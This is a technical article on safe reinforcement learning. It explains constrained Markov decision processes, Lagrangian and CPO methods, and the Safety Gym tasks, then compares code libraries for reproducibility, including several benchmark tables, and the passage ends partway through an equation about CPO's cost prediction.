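# Safe reinforcement learning code libraries and the reproducibility of reported results

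## What a safe reinforcement learning result reports

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its errors can cause harm, which a reward for finishing the task does not discourage. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which records events such as collisions. The agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping its cost under a limit. Researchers mostly train such agents in simulators and compare algorithms by the reward and cost each reaches on a set of standard tasks.

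A typical entry in such a comparison comes from *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025). The algorithm PPO-Lag, trained on the task SafetyPointGoal1-v0 with a cost limit of 25, had a mean return of 22.83 (standard deviation 1.85) and a mean cost of 25.52 (standard deviation 0.56) over ten seeds.

Return is the reward summed over one episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. The cost figure is the episodic cost, the cost signal summed over the same episode. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, so "ten seeds" means the group trained ten agents from scratch under the same settings. The standard deviations measure how much those ten agents' results differed. Each agent trained for 35 million timesteps, choosing one action per timestep. The averages cover only the last 5% of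 those timesteps, so they leave out how often the agent went wrong earlier in training.

### The task

The task derives from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints during training. In the task's name, Point is the robot, Goal is the job, 1 is the difficulty level and v0 is the version.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe Point as a simple robot on a flat plane, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. It senses its surroundings through simulated lidar, in which each sensor detects one kind of object. The task is to drive into a goal circle. Each time the robot arrives, the simulator moves the circle elsewhere and leaves the rest of the layout unchanged. The episode ends after 1,000 timesteps. The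 robot is rewarded for reaching a goal and for moving towards it.

Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive across, and the shortest route to the goal may well cross one. By default, the simulator assigns a cost of 1 to each timestep with an unsafe interaction and 0 to every other timestep. Level 1 also contains a vase, which the robot can hit without incurring a cost. The simulator randomises the layout at the start of each episode so that the agent can't memorise a route.

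An episodic cost of 25 therefore means that the robot spent 25 of its 1,000 timesteps, or 2.5% of the episode, in hazards. One long crossing can give the same cost as a dozen brief passes over the edge. Spoor and colleagues ran the version of the task in Safety Gym's successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which adjusted the Point robot's parameters, among other changes.

### The constrained Markov decision process

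Behind the two numbers stands a formal problem, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. A policy, written $\pi$, assigns to each state a probability for every action; in this literature it is a neural network. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, follow the standard definition and add a cost function and a limit $d$. With $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected cost, the problem is

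$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d .$$

A policy that meets the condition is feasible. A CMDP may have several cost functions, each with its own limit. But Ray and colleagues combine every kind of unsafe interaction in Safety Gym into one cost, and they set $d = 25$ throughout. They evaluate agents on undiscounted sums of reward and cost over the episode, whereas Achiam and colleagues discount later rewards and costs in both expectations.

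The constraint limits the average cost per episode, so a policy with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half satisfies a limit of 25. The CMDP framework also allows stricter constraints, such as a limit on the probability of a bad episode or on the mean cost of the worst episodes. Ray and colleagues mention both, but the benchmark figure is the mean over all episodes.

Ray and colleagues argue for keeping cost out of the reward because a designer who subtracts a penalty from the reward cannot tell, before training, which penalty size will produce the wanted level of safety. They also argue that safety requirements usually saturate, meaning that once behaviour meets the requirement, lowering the cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A limit on cost can express this, unlike a weighted sum of reward and cost.

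### PPO, TRPO, CPO and the Lagrangian idea

Most safe algorithms start from a base learner, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't account for cost. The two most important here are policy-gradient methods. They collect experience with the current policy, estimate each action's advantage (how much better it was than the policy's average behaviour in that state), and adjust the network's parameters to make the better actions more likely. Because the experience came from the old policy, the estimates no longer apply if the new policy moves far from it, and performance can collapse.

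Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) sets a hard limit on how much each update can change the policy. It measures the change by the KL divergence between the old and new policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The theory bounds the divergence in every state, but the practical algorithm in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) bounds the average over states, which performed similarly in the paper's experiments.

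Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) aims for the same restraint with simpler arithmetic. Let $r$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\hat{A}$ the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where the clip function holds $r$ between the two bounds. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a good action more than 20% likelier earns no further credit, while a move in the wrong direction still counts in full. The restraint matters a great deal in practice. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, scored variants on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version with no restraint averaged −0.39.

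Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is TRPO with a limit $d$ on the predicted cost of each new policy. It estimates that cost from the current policy's experience and looks for the update that most improves return within the limit. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no permitted update would bring it back, CPO ignores reward for that step and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far a single exact update can exceed the limit. The bound is loose because it grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and this term is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. In practice, CPO also replaces the exact problem with approximations and sampled estimates.

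Lagrangian methods put a price on cost. They maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

which is return minus $\lambda$ times the excess cost. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, so any base learner can work on it; PPO-Lag is PPO on this objective and TRPO-Lag is TRPO on it. Everything then hangs on $\lambda$. In one experiment by Achiam and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle under a fixed penalty. A weight of 1 gave policies with massive costs, and a weight of 5 gave policies that never learned to collect any reward. So most implementations adjust $\lambda$ during training, upwards when cost exceeds the limit and downwards when it falls below.

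CPO also uses a multiplier internally, but solves for a new one at every update. A Lagrangian method carries $\lambda$ over from one update to the next, so $\lambda$ may stay too low for a while after the agent discovers a new, riskier way to earn reward.

### Two numbers and a threshold

Spoor and colleagues compared three ways of setting $\lambda$, all with PPO as the base learner. One used a fixed value, chosen for each limit from a sweep of 25 values. The other two adjusted $\lambda$ automatically, by gradient ascent (the rule in PPO-Lag) or by PID. Each cell gives mean return, then mean cost. Button1 is a harder task in which the same robot must press the correct buttons.

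| Task and cost limit | Fixed λ | Gradient ascent | PID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal1, limit 10 | 5.80 / 8.49 | 6.62 / 9.06 | 22.34 / 27.47 |
| Goal1, limit 25 | 23.80 / 25.48 | 22.83 / 25.52 | 24.73 / 30.84 |
| Button1, limit 25 | 3.79 / 14.11 | 5.59 / 26.73 | 5.41 / 24.85 |

In the first row, PID's return is more than three times the next highest, but its cost is nearly three times the limit. Ray and colleagues propose ranking every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it. Under that rule, gradient ascent ranks first in that row with a return of 6.62. On Button1, gradient ascent has the highest return but breaks the constraint, so PID ranks first with a slightly lower return. That ranking is fragile because PID's cost there has a standard deviation of 8.39 across seeds, so several of the ten agents probably exceeded the limit of 25 individually.

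The middle row contains the result given at the start. No method in it is feasible, so Spoor and colleagues name no best method. But two of the three misses amount to about half a timestep in a thousand. When Ray and colleagues compare algorithms across many tasks, they ask for an average violation of zero or "within noise of zero". By that standard, a reader might count the fixed multiplier as feasible here. Both readings are reasonable, but a paper has to choose one and apply it to every method.

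Ray and colleagues recommend reporting a third number, the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of timesteps. They recommend it because the agent can do damage while it learns, which end-of-training figures miss. With 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25 per episode, a run whose average episode cost was within the limit has a cost rate of at most 0.025. They concede that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark papers still compare only the return and cost of the final policy.

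### One algorithm, two verdicts

CPO did well in one paper and badly in another, and Achiam co-wrote both. In the 2017 paper, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO approximately enforced the constraint in every environment they tried, while a Lagrangian method with equivalent trust-region updates often over- or under-corrected. Ray and colleagues then ran CPO on the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks. Its average overshoot of the cost limit was 59% of that of plain PPO, which ignores cost, compared with 1.8% for TRPO-Lag and 2.6% for PPO-Lag. CPO earned 78% of plain PPO's return, while TRPO-Lag earned 33% and PPO-Lag 24%, so a table showing only returns would have ranked CPO first among the safe methods.

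Ray and colleagues attribute the reversal to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new tasks are harder. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar account: Safety Gym revealed the limits of CPO and changed the direction of his work. This probably explains most of the reversal, but the algorithm also changed. The 2017 version of CPO usually constrained an inflated cost that included a learned prediction of future failures, and the main learning curves plot that inflated cost. The later version left out the predictor. An ablation in the 2017 paper suggests that the predictor matters only modestly, since CPO nearly met the constraint without it, though that test used the older tasks.

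Results with the same label can come from different experiments. Ray and colleagues report on PPO-Lag with the Point robot, the level 1 Goal task and a limit of 25, as do Spoor and colleagues. But Ray and colleagues based their PPO on Spinning Up, an educational code resource from OpenAI, while Spoor and colleagues used OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Setting | Ray and colleagues | Spoor and colleagues |
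| --- | --- | --- |
| Task suite | Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium |
| Training length | 10 million timesteps | 35 million timesteps |
| Seeds | 3 | 10 |
| Policy network | two layers of 256 units, tanh | two layers of 512 units, ELU |
| Timesteps per batch of experience | 30,000 | 20,000 |

Spoor and colleagues also rescale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, which isn't evident from the name PPO-Lag. A difference in return between the two papers could come from any of these settings, and a third group that wants to beat "PPO-Lag on Goal1" has to decide which paper's version to compare against.

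Producing a comparison that another group could repeat, or judging whether a published one is sound, requires knowing how each of these choices affects the return and the cost. The choices arise in roughly this order: the code library, and whether its version of an algorithm agrees with other versions; the implementation details that a safe method inherits from PPO or TRPO; how the code estimates cost and compares it with the limit; the rule for ending an episode early; the tuning of $\lambda$; the task version; the cost limit; and the number of seeds, along with the tuning effort and training length for each method.

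## Choosing a code library

A researcher who needs a PPO-Lag result can write the algorithm from scratch or use a library, which already contains base learners, safety methods and code for running the simulator and logging return and cost. Libraries differ in their version of PPO, their λ settings and the tasks they mainly support, so choosing one determines much of the experiment's setup.

### OpenAI's code and its first replacements

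The oldest of these libraries is safety-starter-agents, the code behind Ray and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI released it in November 2019 to make the results easier to reproduce. It runs PPO, TRPO, PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and CPO on Safety Gym. According to SourcePulse's summary of the repository, *safety-starter-agents*, it also has experimental versions of SAC and SAC-Lag. SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy, meaning that it reuses experience from older policies, unlike on-policy algorithms such as PPO and TRPO.

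OpenAI wrote this code to compare its algorithms with one another, not to get the best performance from any single one. Its PPO omits the observation normalisation, reward normalisation and clipped value loss found in many other versions, and stops each update early instead. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and cautioned that the results don't indicate the best each class of algorithm could do.

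OpenAI's safety-starter-agents code needs version 1 of the machine-learning framework TensorFlow, which its makers deprecated years ago. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI has not maintained the repository since its release, and SourcePulse marks it as archived. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the issue list, *openai/safety-starter-agents issues and pull requests*, still has open entries about a missing system library, the lack of a file that specifies the software environment, and poor results for SAC-Lag on the Goal1 task. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for safe driving research, cites the deprecated framework and tightly coupled modules as reasons for building a new library.

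Sven Gronauer's library, *RL-Safety-Algorithms*, has a narrower purpose. According to its documentation, he tested the code on Bullet-Safety-Gym, his own suite of tasks, which merges environments from several earlier papers into one code base and uses the PyBullet physics engine. The suite's 2022 report, *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, gives baselines from five policy-gradient algorithms. The library accepts any task with the interface of OpenAI's Gym, which many simulators share, and includes benchmark scripts that Gronauer ran on a 64-core processor. He made seven commits (saved changes to the code) and no numbered release.

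### SafePO and OmniSafe

Two newer libraries, OmniSafe and SafePO (Safe Policy Optimization), come from largely the same people. Ten researchers at Peking University wrote OmniSafe, and at least eight of them also wrote Safety-Gymnasium. Ji, Zhang and colleagues released SafePO with Safety-Gymnasium and offer its 16 algorithms as a validation tool for other researchers.

SafePO keeps each algorithm's training procedure in a single file and imports common parts, such as the Lagrange multiplier, from a shared module. A reader can therefore follow PPO-Lag from the first line to the last without tracing a hierarchy of classes. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* gives the steps. The code rescales actions to lie between −1 and 1 and normalises observations, which its developers found consistently better than leaving them raw. Once per epoch (one round of collecting experience and updating), it compares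 the cost of the current episodes with the limit and adjusts λ. It then trains the policy on the combined advantage

$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda},$$

where $A_R$ and $A_C$ are the estimated advantages for reward and cost. The division by $1 + \lambda$ stops the size of the training signal from growing as λ rises.

OmniSafe covers far more algorithms. Its 2023 preprint lists 33, including on-policy methods such as CPO and PPO-Lag, off-policy methods such as SAC-Lag, model-based methods, which learn to predict the environment and use the predictions to plan or train, and offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. To support them all, the developers put two layers between algorithm and task. A wrapper handles the interaction with the simulator, such as resetting it when an episode ends, and an adapter converts one kind of safety problem into another. For example, Sauté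 RL adds the remaining cost budget to what the agent observes, and users can make this change by swapping the adapter without touching the rest of the code. The library can also run several training processes at once, which periodically synchronise their weights and pool their gradients.

The drawback of this design is that no single file contains the whole algorithm. Someone checking how OmniSafe computes a cost has to look in the adapter and the wrapper as well as in the algorithm's own code.

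OmniSafe also has the most extensive published results of the six libraries. Its *On-Policy Algorithms* has tables, training curves and logs for its on-policy methods, along with the script that produces them. The script collects 20,000 timesteps per epoch for 500 epochs, or 10 million in all, with the seeds 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. To reproduce the tables, users must edit the script to give each task's full name and version, because it lists names such as SafetyHopper where the tables use SafetyHopperVelocity-v1. The developers also recommend using a CPU rather than a GPU to match their results, since they tested all the on-policy algorithms that way.

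Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) published a six-page version of the OmniSafe preprint in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Development of the library has slowed since, but it was still continuing in mid-2025. RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / omnisafe* counted 189 commits between November 2022 and early 2025, the last about four months old at the time, and awesome.facts.dev's *omnisafe* recorded another around July 2025.

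### FSRL and CRAX

FSRL (Fast Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Zuxin Liu and Zijian Guo maintain, implements seven algorithms: CPO, FOCOPS, CVPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG. It builds on Tianshou, a general reinforcement learning library, and reuses many of its modules. It installs Bullet-Safety-Gym by default and also supports Safety-Gymnasium. Its main selling point is that users can load settings tuned for a particular task. The maintainers also promised a practical tuning guide, but the FSRL documentation still listed it only as planned in July 2026. FSRL 0.1.0 was still the latest release on Python's package index in late 2024.

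Libraries can use similar names for different algorithms. FSRL's "PPOLagrangian" adjusts λ with the PID rule, while OmniSafe's "PPOLag" uses gradient ascent and its PID version is called "CPPOPID". A paper that compares against PPO-Lag from FSRL has therefore tested a different algorithm from one that uses OmniSafe's. FSRL's off-policy methods also differ in that they update λ from the current policy's episodes instead of from stored experience, because the maintainers had found that using stored experience could perform poorly.

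The newest library, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), also introduces a new set of tasks. Its simulator and algorithms are both written in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for GPUs. CRAX has eight tasks at three difficulty levels, seven safe algorithms built mostly on PPO, plain PPO for reference, and SAC and SAC-Lag. It simulates physics with MJX, the JAX version of MuJoCo, the engine used by Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium. On identical hardware, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments takes two weeks on one GPU, compared with nearly a year using Safety-Gymnasium. But they made most of the tasks they inherited harder, so scores on those tasks aren't comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium scores.

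### The defaults side by side

The table gives each library's settings for PPO-Lag. "In the code" or "in the configuration" marks a value that a user has to look up in the repository. RL-Safety-Algorithms is missing because Gronauer's documentation lists no defaults.

| Library | Framework | Cost limit | Initial λ | Rule for changing λ | Policy network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safety-starter-agents | TensorFlow 1 | 25 | in the code | gradient ascent, rate in the code | 2 layers of 256, tanh |
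| SafePO | PyTorch | 25 | 0.001 | Adam, rate 0.035 | 64 units, or 256 for the Ant and Doggo robots |
| OmniSafe | PyTorch | 25 | in the configuration | gradient ascent, rate in the configuration | 2 layers of 64, tanh |
| FSRL | PyTorch with Tianshou | in the configuration | in the configuration | PID, gains in the configuration | in the configuration |
| CRAX | JAX | 25 | 0 | gradient ascent on cost per timestep, rate 3 | 4 layers of 32, Swish |

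The learning rates for λ look easy to compare and aren't. Suppose the average episode costs 50 and the limit is 25. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives the textbook rule,

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C - d),\; 0\big),$$

under which a rate $\eta$ of 0.035 would raise λ by 0.035 × 25, or 0.875, in one update. SafePO has the same rate but passes the excess cost to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size, and Adam's first step is about 0.035 however large the excess is. CRAX measures the excess per timestep. In an episode of 1,000 timesteps the excess of 25 becomes 0.025, so a plain gradient step at CRAX's rate of 3 would add 0.075. In this example the library with the largest rate moves λ less than a tenth as far as the textbook rule at 0.035. A paper that reports "a λ learning rate of 0.035" has therefore left out the optimiser and the unit of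 cost, both of which a reader needs to reproduce the update.

OmniSafe lets the user choose the optimiser for λ, so even the library's name doesn't settle the question.

### What a shared library fixes

If a group adds a new method to OmniSafe and compares it with OmniSafe's PPO-Lag, both methods use the same training loop, which decides how many timesteps to collect before each update and how to estimate advantages. They also share a logger, which matters because return and cost depend on which policy the code evaluates and over how many episodes. FSRL's example evaluation script, for instance, runs 20 episodes and can load either the final policy or the best one saved during training. Because both methods share the loop, logger and default settings, those choices can't explain a difference between them, as they could if the methods came from different libraries.

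The arrangement does not correct an error that both methods share. An open issue for safety-starter-agents is titled "same random seed for train_env and test_env". If the report is right, the code would evaluate an agent on some of the layouts it was trained on, and every result produced with that part of the code would have the same flaw.

FSRL's maintainers believe that errors have already spread this way. They attribute CPO's failure to meet the constraint on Safety Gym to OpenAI's implementation, and warn that many papers that adopted that code may have reported the same failure. They claim that their own version meets the constraint on most tasks with suitable settings. Ray and colleagues had blamed approximation errors in the algorithm.

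OmniSafe's benchmark is a partial test, because its CPO is written in a different framework from OpenAI's. It stayed under the cost limit of 25 on all six velocity tasks, where a walking, running or swimming robot must stay below a set speed. But it exceeded the limit on all eight navigation tasks, which come from the Goal and Button families of Safety Gym, with mean costs between 28.84 and 48.92. A bug in OpenAI's code can't explain these failures unless OmniSafe inherited it. Difficult tasks or unsuitable settings seem to me more likely causes than a coding error, and unsuitable settings would be consistent with the FSRL claim.

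A shared library also doesn't ensure that a baseline's default settings work well on every task. OmniSafe's PPO-Lag kept its mean cost under the limit of 25 on five of the six velocity tasks, but on only three of the eight navigation tasks. On the two Button tasks with the Car robot, it earned average returns of 0.33 and 0.76 at costs of about 50, while plain PPO earned 17.51 and 21.35 at far higher cost. A new method that beats PPO-Lag on those two tasks has only beaten a baseline that earned very little return and still exceeded the cost limit.

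CRAX has the same weakness. Its developers, Tomilin and colleagues, took their PPO settings from Brax, a JAX simulator whose defaults other researchers had tuned for locomotion without constraints. When the developers lowered PPO's clipping parameter from 0.3 to 0.1, the return of PPO-Lag on their block-pushing task rose from 25.3 to 81.2, with cost still just under 25.

Reported results can differ even for the same algorithm in the same library. In OmniSafe's benchmark, PPO-Lag on SafetyPointGoal1-v0 has a mean return of 12.96 and a mean cost of 25.80. Spoor and colleagues also used OmniSafe and reported 22.83 and 25.52, but they trained for longer, used larger networks and rescaled the cost gradient. The benchmark page also has two figures for plain PPO on SafetyAntVelocity-v1, 4,295.96 in one table and 5,977.73 in another, and gives the training length only for the second.

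### Where recent baselines come from

The move from OpenAI's code to OmniSafe is partly visible in OpenAI's repository, where the most recent issue recommends OmniSafe as an alternative. By then there was also a replacement for OpenAI's tasks. OpenAI's Safety Gym depends on mujoco-py, a link between Python and MuJoCo whose updates ended after 2021. OmniSafe's developers direct users to Safety-Gymnasium, which doesn't need mujoco-py. The same researchers therefore provided both working tasks and working baselines.

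Spoor and colleagues (2025) used a base learner from OmniSafe for every method in their comparison of λ rules. Tomilin and colleagues (2026) used OmniSafe to check their own PPO-Lag. They trained OmniSafe's version with its default configuration on SafetyAntVelocity-v1, using ten seeds and 2 million timesteps, and compared the learning curves. The baselines in their main results use their own JAX code, so CRAX's PPO-Lag results don't come from OmniSafe's implementation.

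Two papers can't show how common the practice is. GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark a repository, are a rough measure of interest. OmniSafe had 899 in early 2025 and, according to SourcePulse's *omnisafe*, 1,121 by May 2026. SafePO's reputation rests more on its release alongside Safety-Gymnasium, and neither paper takes a baseline from it. Because the two libraries share most of their authors, agreement between them is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between either one and independent code.

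### Picking one and recording it

OmniSafe is the sensible starting point for comparing many published methods on Safety-Gymnasium, provided that the group retunes PPO-Lag on the navigation tasks. SafePO suits someone who wants to change one algorithm and understand every line of it. FSRL is the natural choice for Bullet-Safety-Gym, or for SAC-Lag with λ updates from fresh episodes. CRAX lets a group with one good GPU run large sweeps and many seeds, but the group has to run every baseline itself because older scores aren't comparable with its results. The safety-starter-agents library is mainly useful for reproducing the 2019 Safety Gym figures, and RL-Safety-Algorithms for reproducing the older Bullet-Safety-Gym baselines.

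A group should record the commit hash of whichever library it picks, which identifies the exact state of the code. A version number may not be enough. RL-Safety-Algorithms has no releases, and one of FSRL's installation commands fetches whatever the main branch contains that day, so two users who follow the same instructions a month apart can end up with different code.

The configuration file needs to include every value the run used. OmniSafe loads a preset file for each algorithm and lets users override parts of it from a script or the command line, so a list of overrides is meaningful only with the preset from the same commit. FSRL saves the full configuration in the same folder as the run's logs, and a group can publish that file.

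Dependency versions matter because the simulator and the learning framework are separate packages that change independently. The record should include the versions of Python, PyTorch or JAX, MuJoCo, Gymnasium and the task suite. The package manager pip can list most of these with one command. The record should also include the device and the number of parallel processes and environments. Even with this record, results from OpenAI's code may not repeat exactly on a different machine, according to SourcePulse.

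## Checking that two implementations of one algorithm agree

A commit hash and a saved configuration let another group rerun the same code, but they don't show that the code correctly implements the algorithm it is named after. The usual check is to compare it with another group's implementation, on the reasoning that two groups working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake.

Two implementations agree if, with the same settings on the same task, their returns and costs have about the same average and spread across seeds. Individual runs won't match even with the same seed, because the implementations draw random numbers in a different order and the runs diverge almost at once. An implementation that scores well above the reference also fails this test. A paper that uses such a version as its "PPO" baseline is not comparing against the PPO of earlier papers.

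The Safety-Gymnasium paper describes how Ji and colleagues checked SafePO. They implemented each algorithm from its original paper, making sure of details such as gradients flowing through the same quantities. Where a widely accepted public version existed, they compared the two line by line. Then they trained SafePO and older libraries on the same tasks and compared the scores. Almost all the published evidence comes from training, which measures the size of a difference between implementations but doesn't identify its cause. Reading the code can find a missing term, though not how much it matters.

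### Plain learners in three libraries

In the OmniSafe preprint, Ji and colleagues compared seven base learners with the versions in Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, a popular general-purpose library that covers five of the seven. They used the six velocity tasks and reported only return, since base learners ignore cost. The table gives the PPO results as a mean and standard deviation over ten evaluations with several seeds.

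| Task | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 4,296 ± 658 | 2,607 ± 1,416 | 1,781 ± 781 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 ± 1,564 | 6,299 ± 1,692 | 5,075 ± 2,225 |
| Hopper | 2,680 ± 922 | 1,835 ± 862 | 839 ± 351 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 ± 608 | 677 ± 190 | 763 ± 170 |
| Swimmer | 113 ± 20 | 38 ± 9 | 274 ± 88 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 ± 1,547 | 3,748 ± 1,833 | 3,304 ± 706 |

No library has the highest return on every task. With PPO, OmniSafe has the highest return on four tasks, but its return on HalfCheetah is little more than half of Tianshou's. On Swimmer, Stable-Baselines3's return is more than seven times Tianshou's. With TRPO, Stable-Baselines3 has the highest return on four of the six tasks.

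Settings account for some of this. The Stable-Baselines3 runs used settings tailored to each task, while OmniSafe used one set for all six. This probably explains the gap on Swimmer, where Stable-Baselines3's returns were about 2.5 times OmniSafe's with PPO, TRPO and TD3 (an off-policy algorithm). A bug in OmniSafe's PPO couldn't produce the same gap in all three. But tailored settings didn't help everywhere, since Stable-Baselines3 had the lowest PPO return on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d.

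On all six tasks, the OmniSafe and Tianshou implementations of SAC agreed closely, with returns that differed by at most 12% of the lower one. The largest disagreement was for the simplest algorithm, the plain policy gradient, which earned 2,769 on Ant in OmniSafe and 145 in Tianshou. The disagreement for PPO was between these two, partly because its code contains many choices that its published description leaves out.

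Training length can affect returns more than the choice of library. This is why OmniSafe's documentation gives two different returns for PPO on Ant. The preprint's learning curves for the library comparison cover 1 million timesteps, while the higher return comes from agents trained for 10 million. On Humanoid, the same PPO code had a return of 1,106 in the short runs and 9,116 in the long ones, a far larger gap than any between the libraries on that task.

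The comparison may not have held training length constant. OmniSafe's TD3 return on Humanoid, 5,798, also appears in a later table of the preprint, where Ji and colleagues explain that the off-policy Humanoid results come from 3 million timesteps, three times the length of the other off-policy runs. They give no length for the Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3 runs, which had returns of 3,838 and 3,511. If those runs stopped at 1 million timesteps, OmniSafe's higher return on Humanoid may come from extra training.

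Tianshou's Walker2d results also probably contain a copying error. The mean return is 3,372.59 for both TRPO and a related algorithm, natural policy gradient, but the standard deviations differ. Two separate sets of runs would be very unlikely to match to the second decimal place.

Ji and colleagues conclude that this check gives confidence in the reliability of OmniSafe's algorithms. The figures support only the claim that OmniSafe's base learners learn these tasks about as well as established ones do. Except for SAC, they don't show that the libraries implement the same thing, and they can't show anything about the code that handles cost.

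### SafePO against the older safe libraries

In the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues compare SafePO's CPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag with the versions in safety-starter-agents. They also compare CPO and TRPO-Lag with the versions in RL-Safety-Algorithms, and SafePO's FOCOPS with its original authors' code. FOCOPS (First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space) solves much the same constrained problem as CPO at each update but avoids CPO's second-order approximations, which require a lot of computation.

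The comparison covers ten tasks, four for navigation and the six velocity tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and at least three seeds. Scores are normalised, so a return of 0.5 is half of what plain PPO earned on that task, and a cost above 1 means the agent exceeded the limit. In the table below, the last column is the paper's summary score, the mean return divided by the mean cost. The other columns are derived from the paper's scores for individual tasks.

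| Algorithm | Code | Mean return | Mean cost | Tasks over the limit | Return ÷ cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | SafePO | 0.50 | 0.90 | 4 of 10 | 0.56 |
| CPO | safety-starter-agents | 0.46 | 1.73 | 7 of 10 | 0.27 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.25 | 1.49 | 5 of 10 | 0.17 |
| TRPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.52 | 1.02 | 5 of 10 | 0.51 |
| TRPO-Lag | safety-starter-agents | 0.35 | 0.87 | 3 of 10 | 0.40 |
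| TRPO-Lag | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.38 | 0.82 | 2 of 10 | 0.46 |
| PPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.44 | 0.69 | 3 of 10 | 0.64 |
| PPO-Lag | safety-starter-agents | 0.32 | 0.77 | 2 of 10 | 0.41 |
| FOCOPS | SafePO | 0.47 | 0.89 | 4 of 10 | 0.52 |
| FOCOPS | original code | 0.64 | 1.66 | 4 of 10 | 0.39 |

SafePO has the best ratio for every algorithm, and Ji and colleagues conclude that it matches or outperforms the other implementations. But the ratio is a poor measure for a problem with a cost limit. A policy with a return of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5 scores 1.0, while one with a return of 0.9 and a cost of exactly 1.0 scores 0.9, even though both are feasible and the second has a much higher return. Averaging over tasks also hides violations. SafePO's CPO has a mean cost of 0.90, which looks safe, but it exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks, and its low costs on the velocity tasks brought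 the mean down.

Counting violations reverses the result for the Lagrangian methods. SafePO's TRPO-Lag exceeded the limit on more tasks than either older version. Most of these violations were small, but on Humanoid its cost was 2.38 times the limit.

The two FOCOPS implementations mostly earn similar returns on the velocity tasks, for example 0.71 in SafePO and 0.73 in the original code on Humanoid, but they disagree on navigation. On CarButton1, the original code earned 0.53 at six times the cost limit, almost as if it had no constraint, while SafePO's version earned 0.04 at 1.21 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the original code, also introduced the velocity tasks, so its settings may not suit navigation. A bug in either version could also explain these results.

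On Humanoid, the safety-starter-agents versions of CPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag all earned rewards between 0.05 and 0.07, while SafePO's versions earned 0.71 or 0.72. Because all three safety-starter-agents methods failed in the same way, the cause is probably something they share, such as the base learner or its settings. Running plain PPO and TRPO from safety-starter-agents would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include them.

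Those three agents also had very low costs, at most 0.19 of the limit. A humanoid that has barely learned to move can't break a speed limit. OmniSafe's off-policy algorithms didn't violate the Humanoid constraint within 1 million timesteps either. Ji and colleagues suspected that the agents hadn't yet learned to run, so they used the results from 3 million timesteps instead. Near-zero costs from two implementations are therefore useful evidence of agreement only if both also earn a reasonable return.

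### Why does CPO break its limit?

The best-known disagreement about an implementation concerns CPO's failures on Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors, while FSRL's maintainers blame the code and its settings.

The approximation in question is CPO's prediction of what the next policy will cost. Before each update, CPO measures the cost of the current policy $\pi$ and estimates the cost of a candidate policy $\pi'$ as

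$$J_C(\pi') \approx J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C(s,a)\big],$$

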